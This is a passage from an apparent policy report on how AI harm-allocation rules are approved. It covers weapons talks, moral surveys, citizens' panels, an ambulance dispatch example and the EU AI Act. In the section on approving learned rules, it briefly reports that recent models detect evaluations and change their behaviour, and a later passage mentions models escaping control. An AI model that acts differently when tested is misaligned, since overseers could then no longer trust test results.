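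The people most at risk from autonomous weapons are usually civilians in another country. They do not elect the government that approves the weapon, cannot appeal against its decision and may never learn that it made one. By contrast, the disabled people who feared German triage rules could take their complaint to court. Secret reviews offer neither the published reasons nor the appeals that Daniels requires of a fair process. The reports to Congress partly provide the private explanation to elected representatives that Lazar would accept, but members of Congress answer to American voters.

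Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether reviewers treat similar weapons alike, and whether weapons that passed their tests then performed as predicted in combat. The military argument for secrecy justifies hiding thresholds and sensor data, but it is much weaker for the number of weapons reviewed, refused or exempted by waiver. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapons had been reviewed, and the disclosure did no obvious damage. Governments could also test their reviewers' consistency without revealing anything about a real weapon by having them assess the same fictional one, much as British ethics committees assessed the same application.

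### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement might contain, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would be asked to conduct legal reviews and encouraged to exchange practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The draft would not create an outside reviewer.

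Delegations changed the text considerably in the final week. The chair removed a paragraph against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, according to a transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. The text on legal reviews had changed to "must" by the last day. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that this added nothing to states' existing obligations, and that no state had to share source code or training data (United Nations).

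The group did agree on a broad description of the weapons. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so it should cover weapons that the American military treats as semi-autonomous only because of its own policy. But the group did not agree on when states should review modified weapons. This is a serious gap, because a software update can change how a weapon selects targets long after its legal review.

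States remain divided over what should follow, as their statements in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* show:

- Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted to begin negotiations. Austria hoped for a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", while Panama wanted both prohibitions and specific regulations.
- The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when to review modifications. It also favoured voluntary exchanges about national practice.
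- Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own form of human control.
- India preferred further discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology. China supported developing the rules further, but by consensus.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for the requirements on legal review to become binding. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It wants limits on the rest, such as on where and for how long they may operate.

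The review conference in November 2026 reached a compromise. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules, but early on 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The resulting rules could be binding or optional, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations, while activists also blamed the United States.

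### The General Assembly in New York

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its decisions. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, which led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly could also open treaty negotiations over Russia's objections, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that the countries building them don't join might have as little direct effect. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the subject out of the Geneva convention.

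## Asking the public to set the rules: surveys and citizens' panels

Officials, specialists and companies make most of the decisions described so far, and the public usually comments late or not at all. Researchers and a few governments have instead asked people directly how to divide risk. Surveys collect quick answers from many people. Citizens' panels are much smaller and usually chosen to mirror the population, and their members hear evidence and discuss it before giving a view. Both methods have produced clear majorities on some questions, but the answers depend a good deal on how and when the organisers ask.

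### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a game online about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. In each scene the car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the player clicks on the outcome that seems better. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices.

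Each session had 13 scenes, with one to five characters in each group. The scenes varied the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and which group would die if the car did nothing. Because these features appeared in many combinations, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

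Players' strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so in a choice between the two, players spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly, and cared little whether the car had to swerve.

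Among the nearly 500,000 players who answered questions about themselves, sex, age, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of some preferences but never reversed one. Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western group (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern group made up mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. A carmaker that programmed its cars to follow the world average would therefore favour the young more than players in the Eastern group did and less than those in the Southern group.

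The players volunteered, and Awad and colleagues concede that the sample probably resembles internet users interested in the technology more closely than it resembles the general population. Forty million answers make chance errors tiny but do not correct this bias. The game also told players exactly who would die, whereas a real car mostly compares small and uncertain risks.

The results conflict with German law, which forbids a car to weight lives by age. Awad and colleagues write that public opinion need not be the main arbiter, but that a government which gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. The players also clearly wanted the car to save the larger number of people, a choice that the German parliament left to manufacturers.

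### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Three of the same researchers had already found that people want different things as citizens and as customers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

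Respondents then rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more people. Average support for a law enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

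Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule that sometimes sacrifices passengers would prevent five more a year (invented figures). If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 deaths.

This argument assumes that people will act as they said they would in a 2015 survey, when hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car. The researchers cautioned that attitudes might change. The argument is weaker for robotaxis, because passengers do not choose the software. Still, a regulator that asked people only which car is more moral would badly overestimate support for its rule.

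### From choices to weights

A majority view has to be converted into numbers before a program can use it. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) set out to produce such numbers in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and a computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, so the program needs a way to choose between them.

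The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. Age came up most often, partly because the instructions had used it as an example, followed by healthy or unhealthy behaviour and general health. Then 289 other people compared eight imaginary patients in every possible pair, which gave 8,092 choices. A standard statistical model turned these into a score *p* for each patient, such that

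chance that a respondent picks patient *i* over patient *j* = *pᵢ* ÷ (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness scored 1. The same patient scored 0.24 with skin cancer in remission, 0.10 after a history of five drinks a day, and 0.07 at age 70.

These scores measure how widely people agree on which patient should come first, not how much more they think that patient matters. If everyone thought a 30-year-old should come very slightly ahead of a 31-year-old, everyone would pick the younger patient, and the model would produce an enormous gap between their scores. If the scores were used as weights in a general formula, one healthy 30-year-old would outweigh fourteen healthy 70-year-olds, although respondents were never asked about that trade. Freedman and colleagues saw this problem and used the scores only to break ties.

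Even so, the scores had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary program and the new one both found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients, but the new program matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among people whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers then replaced the scores with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. A tie-breaker apparently needs only a ranking. The American lung score weighs urgency against survival and distance, so the size of each weight matters, and paired choices are a much less reliable guide to size than to ranking. Freedman and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and do not recommend using the numbers. Their respondents were online workers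 who were paid a dollar for about seven minutes and received no medical advice on what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's future.

### Different answers on different days

Surveys of this kind normally ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order so that the repeats were hard to notice. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people. When nearly everybody agreed on a pair, individuals stuck to their choice about 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers went against the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 were consistent throughout.

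Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that broke their pattern. They wavered most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person on different days matched on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of different people matched on 73 per cent. Some of the mismatch between models of the same person comes from the modelling, since even models of an artificial respondent with a fixed rule matched on only 89 per cent.

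A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people over at least three sessions, and their answers to a repeated pair changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, most often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went on, while others varied without any pattern.

People's views can also improve when they change their minds. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people revised their views while explaining them. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then realised that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of them. The later answer is the better one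 to follow if the person has thought of a new reason, but not if the person was tired.

Random errors in people's answers also distort the weights. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer patient A to patient B, but everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten. A's share of the choices falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. The ratio of A's score to B's falls from 9 (90 ÷ 10) to about 4.6 (82 ÷ 18), roughly halving A's advantage although nobody's values have changed.

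Close calls are the more serious problem. In one pair of patients that Boerstler and colleagues used, people chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time. With 52 respondents, that is indistinguishable from an even split. A program that followed the majority would give the kidney to the first kind of patient every time, whereas doctors who shared the respondents' views and decided case by case would give it to each kind about half the time.

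Boerstler and colleagues conclude that studies should not guide policy on such grave matters unless they check whether people's answers last. An approving body could ask people the same questions again a week later, treat the pairs that remain close as ties, and draw lots between them, as New York's ventilator protocol did for patients with equal prospects. It could still rely on the clear cases, where people's answers hardly change.

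### Maryland's forums on ventilators

Deliberation is meant to replace first reactions with considered views. Between May 2012 and May 2014, a team led from Johns Hopkins University held 15 half-day forums across Maryland on who should get a ventilator in a severe influenza pandemic (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, 2018). The 324 participants read a background paper, discussed six principles in small groups, and questioned experts who had been told to give facts but not opinions. Health and disaster workers met separately so that laypeople would not defer to them.

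The organisers could not afford random selection. They recruited laypeople through advertisements, flyers and community groups, and offered them food and a gift card. The lay groups were racially mixed, but 63 per cent of their members had a degree and about the same share were Democrats.

After the discussion, participants said which principle should come first.

| Principle | Laypeople | Health and disaster workers |
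|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Likely to live longest after recovery | 29.3% | 54.9% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| First come, first served | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Fewest stages of life lived so far | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Lottery | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The professionals were nearly twice as likely as the laypeople to put length of life first, so a committee of doctors would probably have chosen a different rule. Compared with white participants, Black participants had about a third of the odds of wanting to use length of life often or always, and more than twice the odds of favouring first come, first served. A statewide average would hide this difference, which matters because a rule based on life expectancy is most likely to disadvantage Black people.

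Hardly anyone put youth first, although about 30 per cent thought it should count often or always. Support for favouring the young was much weaker than in the Moral Machine, but this may be due to the options offered rather than to discussion. The game made players choose between young and old, while the forums offered five other principles.

Views changed most on whether a hospital may take a ventilator from one patient who needs it to give it to another. About half of those who answered both before and after the forum changed their minds, and 63 per cent were in favour afterwards. Elson, Gwon and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Real*, attribute the change to people recognising that reallocation would save more lives. That may well be right, but the published survey results do not show how many people moved in each direction. The organisers' choice of information can also steer a discussion,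 as the graph of average driving did in the British workshops on driving standards.

The Hopkins team published a framework for Maryland in 2017 that only partly followed the forums. It put survival first and lowered a patient's priority because of other illnesses only if those illnesses left the patient less than a year to live, partly because participants had worried about groups whose lives are shorter after years of unequal health care. It left out value to others, the third most popular principle, because bioethicists generally oppose giving key workers extra points. It used age only to break ties, and disability and civil rights advocates later objected even to that.

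The state never adopted the framework. Elson and colleagues report that when covid-19 arrived, hospital groups that ran about half of Maryland's hospitals turned it into a working plan and sent drafts to the governor, who put the plan on hold until hospitals might need it. Some hospitals never received a copy, although the participants had asked for rules that everyone would know in advance. The director of chaplaincy at one small hospital had to search for information on what to do if resources ran out.

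### The NICE Citizens Council

Britain went further and made a citizens' panel part of a public body. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE said that it and its advisers were well qualified to judge science but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values", so in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. A health minister told Parliament that an outside company advertised for applicants and selected members through a mix of random choice and telephone interviews (Hansard, 2002). Members served for three years, and a third left each year.

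The NICE Citizens Council debated general questions and left decisions on particular drugs to others. Its members often voted, and they made fine distinctions that a survey question would probably miss. In the Council's report on age, 25 members wanted NICE to be more generous to an age group if that group would benefit more from a treatment. But 22 opposed favouring people for the social roles they have at a certain age, and 21 opposed favouring those who had had less chance to experience life. In 2008 the Council voted 24 to 2 that NICE should consider the severity of a disease (BioCentury, *Council backs use of disease severity in NICE reviews*, 2008).

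NICE used these views in a guide to social value judgments, which its committees had to consider when they judged treatments. It published the guide in 2005 with 13 principles and revised it in 2008. But the Council only gave advice. According to *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health*, the values in NICE's decisions are ultimately those its board endorses, and the board also drew on government policy, research and its own experience.

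*NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) traces how the Council's influence then faded. NICE normally approves a treatment if it costs no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. After it rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer in 2008, patients and politicians protested, and in 2009 it raised the limit to about £50,000 for some treatments that extend the lives of dying people. In effect, it gave a year gained near death at least 1.7 times the weight of a year gained by other patients (50 ÷ 30).

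The Council's vote on severity points in the same direction, but it did not set how much weight severity should get, and Charlton describes the origin of such rules as unclear. Pressure from patients and politicians certainly came first. NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* records that when the Council voted on possible reasons for exceeding the cost limit, no member accepted "the stakeholders happen to be highly persuasive" as a reason.

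The Council has not met since 2015, and NICE now runs separate public discussions when it wants them. In 2021 it held workshops on health inequalities with 28 members of the public and used the findings in its policy work. In 2023 it consulted 55 people on how to choose topics for guidance, as Murray and Shah (2025) describe in *Focusing On What Matters Most*. This approach is more flexible than a standing council, but it lets NICE decide which questions the public discusses.

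### Whose decision would people accept?

Supporters of citizens' panels often expect people to accept a hard decision more readily when ordinary citizens have made it. Neither Maryland nor NICE tested this, because their panels did not decide any patient's case. To test it properly, researchers would tell some of the people who had lost out that a citizens' panel had made the decision, others that a group of doctors had, and others that a minister had, and then compare their reactions.

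The indirect evidence is not very encouraging. In the tax experiment that Engel reported, people valued influence mainly as a means to the result they wanted. NICE had a citizens' council, published its principles and allowed appeals, yet its cancer decisions caused enough anger to change the rules. Patients who expect to lose have good reason to care more about the outcome than about who chose it. They may also object to the procedure, as many did in comments on the lung score, but it is hard to know whether they would have objected if the same procedure had favoured them.

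Writing about AI in general, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that everyone it affects should have a say in its rules. With colleagues, they ran five studies with 2,508 participants in Britain to find a fairer way to ask people which rules they want. People who did not know whether they would be advantaged or disadvantaged chose a rule that made AI help the worst off first more often than those who knew. This method could make answers less selfish, but Weidinger and Gabriel say it cannot replace democratic decisions.

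It might also produce a different rule. In the earlier example of three people in a car's lane and one beside it, the Moral Machine participants' preference for saving more lives conflicts with protecting whoever faces the greatest risk. The British studies were about social disadvantage, not crashes, so their participants might not have applied the principle this way. But an approving body that wanted a particular answer could make that answer more likely by choosing how to ask.

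### Popular rules and just rules

A rule can be popular and still be unjust. The commentary *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* argues that some widely held values are racist or misogynistic, and that correcting people's factual mistakes will not remove them. A process that aims at moral decisions therefore has to test values by moral argument as well as count how many people hold them.

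The surveys give milder examples of public preferences that disadvantage a small minority, which can lose every such vote. Moral Machine players favoured executives over homeless people. Respondents in the kidney survey cut a patient's score by nine-tenths for heavy drinking, whereas NICE says it does not judge a treatment differently because a patient's own behaviour caused the illness. Some lay participants in Maryland wanted prisoners to wait behind everyone else.

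Most researchers who consult the public accept this objection, but reply that consultation can inform a decision without making it. Elson and colleagues call community consensus "informative, not normative". Regulators can learn from a survey that a rule will cause outrage, or from a forum that specialists have overlooked a harm, as happened in Maryland with life expectancy, and still not adopt the majority's weights.

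The reply is sound, but it gives the authority wide discretion. Officials who may set aside any result they consider unjust can also set aside results that are merely inconvenient, then cite the consultation as support for the rest. Maryland's framework is easier to defend than NICE's higher limit for dying patients, because there is a record of what the public said, where the framework departed from it and why.

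## Designs for a body that approves AI harm rules

The eight approval systems can be compared in two parts, beginning with how each approves a rule.

| Case | Who proposes | Who decides | What they approve | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor lungs (US) | Committee of transplant specialists and patients | Board of the transplant network | Published weights | Simulations of deaths, travel and access |
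| Crash choices (Germany) | Government, drawing on an ethics commission | Parliament on the clause, motor transport authority on vehicles | A clause without weights, then each vehicle type | For the clause, probably just the manufacturer's declaration |
| Self-driving vehicles (Britain) | Transport minister | Parliament on principles, minister on vehicles | Safety principles, then vehicles for particular places | Safety case and tests of driving |
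| Intensive-care triage | Task force (New York), government (Germany) | Nobody finally (New York), parliament (Germany) | A scoring protocol (New York), a criterion (Germany) | None |
| Medical AI (US) | Company | FDA | One product for a stated use | Tests of accuracy, often against an earlier product |
| Medical research | Researchers | Ethics committee | One study | Study plan, consent forms, account of the risks |
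| Aircraft collision avoidance | Engineers working for the regulator | Standards committees, then regulators | The exact software, costs included | Simulations and flight tests |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | The military organisation that wants the weapon | Senior defence officials | One weapon, sometimes with limits on its use | Realistic tests and a legal review |

They differ just as much in how they treat disagreement and change.

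| Case | What happens to dissent | Who can override | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor lungs | Minutes record it, but the board can outvote its specialists | Federal health agency, by ordering a new policy | New proposal and public comment, or an emergency vote |
| Crash choices | The commission printed both sides and the clause left the dispute open | Constitutional Court | New statute |
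| Self-driving vehicles | The ministry summarises objections in public | Either House of Parliament | New draft, in force after 40 days unless a House objects |
| Intensive-care triage | Complaints and lawsuits | Courts and, in the US, the federal civil rights office | New guidelines or statutes |
| Medical AI | Outside advisers may vote in public, without binding the agency | Congress, by statute | New submission, or a change plan the FDA approved earlier |
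| Medical research | Majority vote in the US, consensus if possible in England | In Britain, another committee may pass a rejected study | Amended application |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Members can lodge blocking objections | Regulators, who choose whether to adopt the standard | New edition of the standard |
| Autonomous weapons | Stays secret | Deputy defense secretary, who can waive most requirements | States disagree on when a modified weapon needs a new review |

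### Who settles the numbers

Only the lung board, New York's task force and the aviation committees decided the numbers that determine how harm is divided. In the other cases, the approving body judged a principle, a product or a study, and whoever built the system chose the weights. The FDA saw the sepsis company's thresholds and accepted them.

The evidence these bodies request is nearly always about facts. The lung committee was an exception because it also asked patients and the public to compare the attributes before it chose the weights. The people at risk seldom have a vote. Patients sit on the lung board and pilots on the aviation committees, but no member of Germany's ethics commission specifically represented pedestrians, and foreign civilians have no part in American weapons reviews.

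The systems also work at very different speeds, and both the fastest and the slowest have done damage. The lung board's emergency vote came five weeks after the board first asked for a change, too soon for patients to comment. Aviation committees consult specialists at length, but fifteen years passed between the discovery of the weakness behind the Überlingen collision and the deadline for correcting it on every large aircraft in Europe.

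### Five designs

A legislature that sets the rule by statute and leaves an agency to certify each system has the best claim to decide. Voters can remove the people who chose the rule, and courts can test it against constitutional rights. A company has to persuade a majority of members instead of a few officials, though it may find it easy enough to lobby for vague wording. But few legislators can judge a survival estimate, so they tend to write a criterion without numbers, which gives the agency nothing definite to certify. Companies then make the disputed choices privately, as in Germany, where each manufacturer now decides whether to count victims. A statute with numbers would treat like cases alike across the country, but correcting a mistake would take another statute.

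Under the British design, parliament votes on a minister's principles, and officials with engineering knowledge then apply them to one system at a time, in the place where it will operate. This bases approval on a vote and lets officials refuse a system whose good record elsewhere may not carry over. But a minister may want to promote the industry as well as license it, which gives companies a single office to lobby. Words like "disproportionate" also let people who disagree vote for the same text, so they face the same disagreement with every application. Britain has yet to authorise a vehicle this way, so it is unknown how consistently a minister would decide.

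If a board of experts and affected people publishes its weights, anyone can recalculate a decision. Doctors on the board contribute medical knowledge, patients can explain how the rule affects people, and votes and minutes show who disagreed. A published score also gives a patient the same answer everywhere if people follow it, but in 2024 they did not follow it for about one donated lung in seven. The agency that oversees the board and the professions that fill its seats can put pressure on it. The board also has a weaker right to decide than a parliament, though a legislature could strengthen that right by specifying who sits on the board, what the rule must aim for and which grounds it may never use.

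Expert product review is the best of the five at finding factual errors, because reviewers can demand the data and send a company back for more. It also handles updates fairly well, through approved change plans. Fees, future jobs and close contact with companies expose it to capture, though probably only the weak kind, judging by the FDA. The design offers little help with weights, because a mandate to judge safety and effectiveness doesn't clearly authorise reviewers to decide whose safety comes first, and a moral disagreement may never appear in the file.

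Any of these bodies could add a citizens' panel to advise on the moral weights. Members chosen to mirror the population have no career in the industry, but organisers can steer them through the choice of question and briefing. The panel also needs experts to work out what each option would do. An approving body could easily test the panel's reliability by putting the same question to two separate panels, and could treat the question as open if they disagreed. Researchers exposed the inconsistency of ethics committees in a similar way, by sending them the same application. A panel's view gives the body better grounds for its weights, but the panel is also unelected. A statute could stop officials from quietly ignoring the panel by requiring them to adopt its view or publish their reasons for departing from it.

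### An ambulance system under two of the designs

Suppose an ambulance service covers a town and the villages around it, and the same number of seriously ill people call from the town as from the villages each year. The service buys software to decide where to send the last free ambulance when several serious calls come in at once. Trips to the villages take longer and keep the ambulance away from the next caller, so software that minimises total deaths will tend to favour the town.

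| Rule | Deaths in the town | Deaths in the villages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers' present practice | 58 | 57 | 115 |
| Software set for fewest deaths | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Software set for equal risk | 52 | 52 | 104 |

The equal-risk setting saves eight more villagers than the setting with the fewest deaths, but twelve more people in the town die. Anyone who prefers equal risk must treat a village death as at least 1.5 times as bad as a town death (12 ÷ 8), or value equality enough to accept four more deaths.

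Under expert product review, the company submits the setting that results in the fewest deaths. Reviewers test the software on recorded calls from services that supplied no training data, and find that it often misses a cardiac arrest when the caller speaks the language badly. After the company fixes this, the reviewers compare 100 deaths with 115 and approve the product. The process doesn't require anyone to mention that three more villagers will die each year than before.

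A board with members from the town and the villages would argue mostly about how to divide the risk between them. Suppose it chooses equal risk and publishes its reasons. If it takes a year longer than the reviewers would have, and the dispatchers carry on as before, 15 more people die in that year than under the company's setting. The board could also miss the fault with callers' language, because simulations usually treat the software's predictions as correct.

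The two bodies could share the work. Once reviewers had checked the predictions, they could provisionally allow a setting with 46 deaths a year in the town and 56 in the villages while the board debated the permanent rule. That setting would lead to two more deaths a year than the company's, but both areas would be safer than they are now. If the board wanted a citizens' panel, it could use the table to ask members whether equal risk is worth four more deaths a year. That would be a much better question than a choice between two imaginary patients, because the answer would bear directly on the size of the weight.

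### Approving a learned rule

A learned system may have no decision rule written as a sentence or table that the body can read. The body can instead approve the objective the developer trained the system to pursue, the system's behaviour in tests, or limits it must not cross.

An objective such as "fewest deaths within thirty days" is short enough for laypeople to debate. Debating the objective would work well for ACAS X, because a computer calculated every instruction directly from the stated penalties. Training ties a system's behavior less closely to its objective. A network that learned from old dispatch records may have picked up the dispatchers' habits, and may match its stated objective only in common situations.

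Tests of behaviour can reveal a weight that nobody wrote down. An examiner could give the software pairs of invented emergency calls and gradually change one call until the software sends the ambulance to the other patient. Suppose an ambulance would cut a town patient's risk of death by 6 percentage points, and the software sends it to a village patient only if it would cut the risk there by more than 9. The software is acting as if the town patient counted 1.5 times as much as the village patient. The longer trip to the village may explain some or all of this difference, because it leaves later callers without an ambulance. The examiner could check by repeating the test with several ambulances free.

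Passing many tests does not rule out rare failures. If software never favours the wrong patient in *n* randomly chosen test calls, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than about 3 ÷ *n* of similar calls. After 3,000 clean tests, the software could still fail in about one call in a thousand, or 200 times a year in a service that handles 200,000 calls. Even this limit holds only if the test calls resemble real ones and the software treats both the same way. Rost points out that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve this. A small program trained only on ambulance calls is unlikely to behave differently when tested, but dispatch software built on a general model might.

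Limits are easier to enforce, because a short, ordinary program can check every instruction from the learned system. For example, it could block an instruction to send the nearest ambulance to a minor injury while somebody with a suspected cardiac arrest is waiting. But such a program affects only extreme cases, and the difference between 40 and 52 deaths in the town comes from thousands of routine ones. An approving body would probably need to approve an objective, test behaviour against it, and set limits.

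### Updates, evidence and general models

If a company updates its software every three months and review takes a year, the body will finish each review after the company has replaced the version under review. An FDA-style change plan solves part of this problem if it covers who bears the harm. A plan that required only that total deaths not rise would allow an ambulance update with 36 deaths in the town and 63 in the villages, since the total falls from 100 to 99. A ceiling on deaths in each area would prevent this.

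The developer usually holds most of the evidence as well. Delegation to Boeing showed what can happen when the regulator's own staff are not told what the company's engineers know. To reduce this dependence, the approving body could keep its own set of test calls, collected from ambulance services, which no developer has seen. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, suggests giving each document in an application a digital fingerprint, so that any later alteration could be detected. This would help an inquiry after a death, though a fingerprint cannot show that a test result was honest in the first place.

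General models raise a different problem, because the same one may answer school questions, write software and sort emergency calls. A licence for the model would say little about any of these uses. Saparning therefore proposes licensing each deployment: this model, with these controls, for this task, in this jurisdiction. The system would get five scores out of 100, for risk, alignment with intended goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and ease of audit. A regulator would approve it if

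min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* stands for the thresholds that the jurisdiction sets for that field. Taking the lowest score means that high accuracy cannot make up for the lack of an off switch. Certificates would expire, and regulators could attach conditions or revoke them after a serious incident.

The formula needs repair because Saparning defines risk as expected harm, so, read literally, a more dangerous system scores higher and passes more easily. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Even if both scores were reversed, someone would have to choose the thresholds, which the proposal leaves to each jurisdiction. Licensing each deployment separately still makes sense for harm-allocation rules, because the balance between town and villages depends on where the ambulances are.

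### How the EU treats emergency triage and dispatch

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some emergency-service software as "high-risk". The Act's wording, quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, covers programs that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call waiting in the queue is also high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that only transcribes calls, forecasts floods or estimates patients' recovery times for managing hospital beds falls outside this category.

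Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies that make dispatch software check their own compliance, with no outside body involved, even though the software is classed as high-risk. The Commission can change this after considering how well self-checking works and whether outside assessors have the capacity. For now, companies must prepare a great deal before selling such software in the EU, but they do not need public authorisation.

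Triage software that also counts as a medical device gets more scrutiny. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sends such software through the approval procedure for medical devices and makes the AI requirements part of that assessment. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that device law exempts only some of the lowest-risk products from assessment by an outside body. These outside assessors, called notified bodies, are often private firms.

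The boundary gives companies an incentive to leave clinical advice out of their programs. The Commission's examples include a program that ranks patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment". Its maker could check that program itself, even though the ranking decides who waits. If the maker added clinical advice about individual patients, the program would probably become a medical device and need an outside assessor.

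The high-risk rules have not started. The amendments delayed those for emergency triage and dispatch software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which the Commission had requested from Europe's standards bodies in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

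Software in use before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new copies of the same model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged dispatch program to new customers after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline should cover most ambulance services.

The Act also lets a company whose software keeps learning describe future changes in its first assessment, and those changes then need no new assessment. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that for dispatch software the company both writes and approves the plan. The fundamental rights assessment, which public bodies must carry out before they use a high-risk system, is probably the best place to discuss weights. The EU's AI Office is to write a questionnaire for this assessment and could ask which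 patients will wait longer.

### Proposals to license AI

Most licensing proposals address another danger, that a very capable model could escape control or help somebody cause a catastrophe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme in which American developers would need permission to train such a model, publish it or sell access to it. They draw on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Nuclear regulators give separate permission to build a reactor and to operate it. An ambulance service could similarly run new software in the background while its dispatchers make the decisions, then seek permission to let the software send crews. Mark and Scher expect American courts to accept licensing if Congress enacts it, but worry that agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

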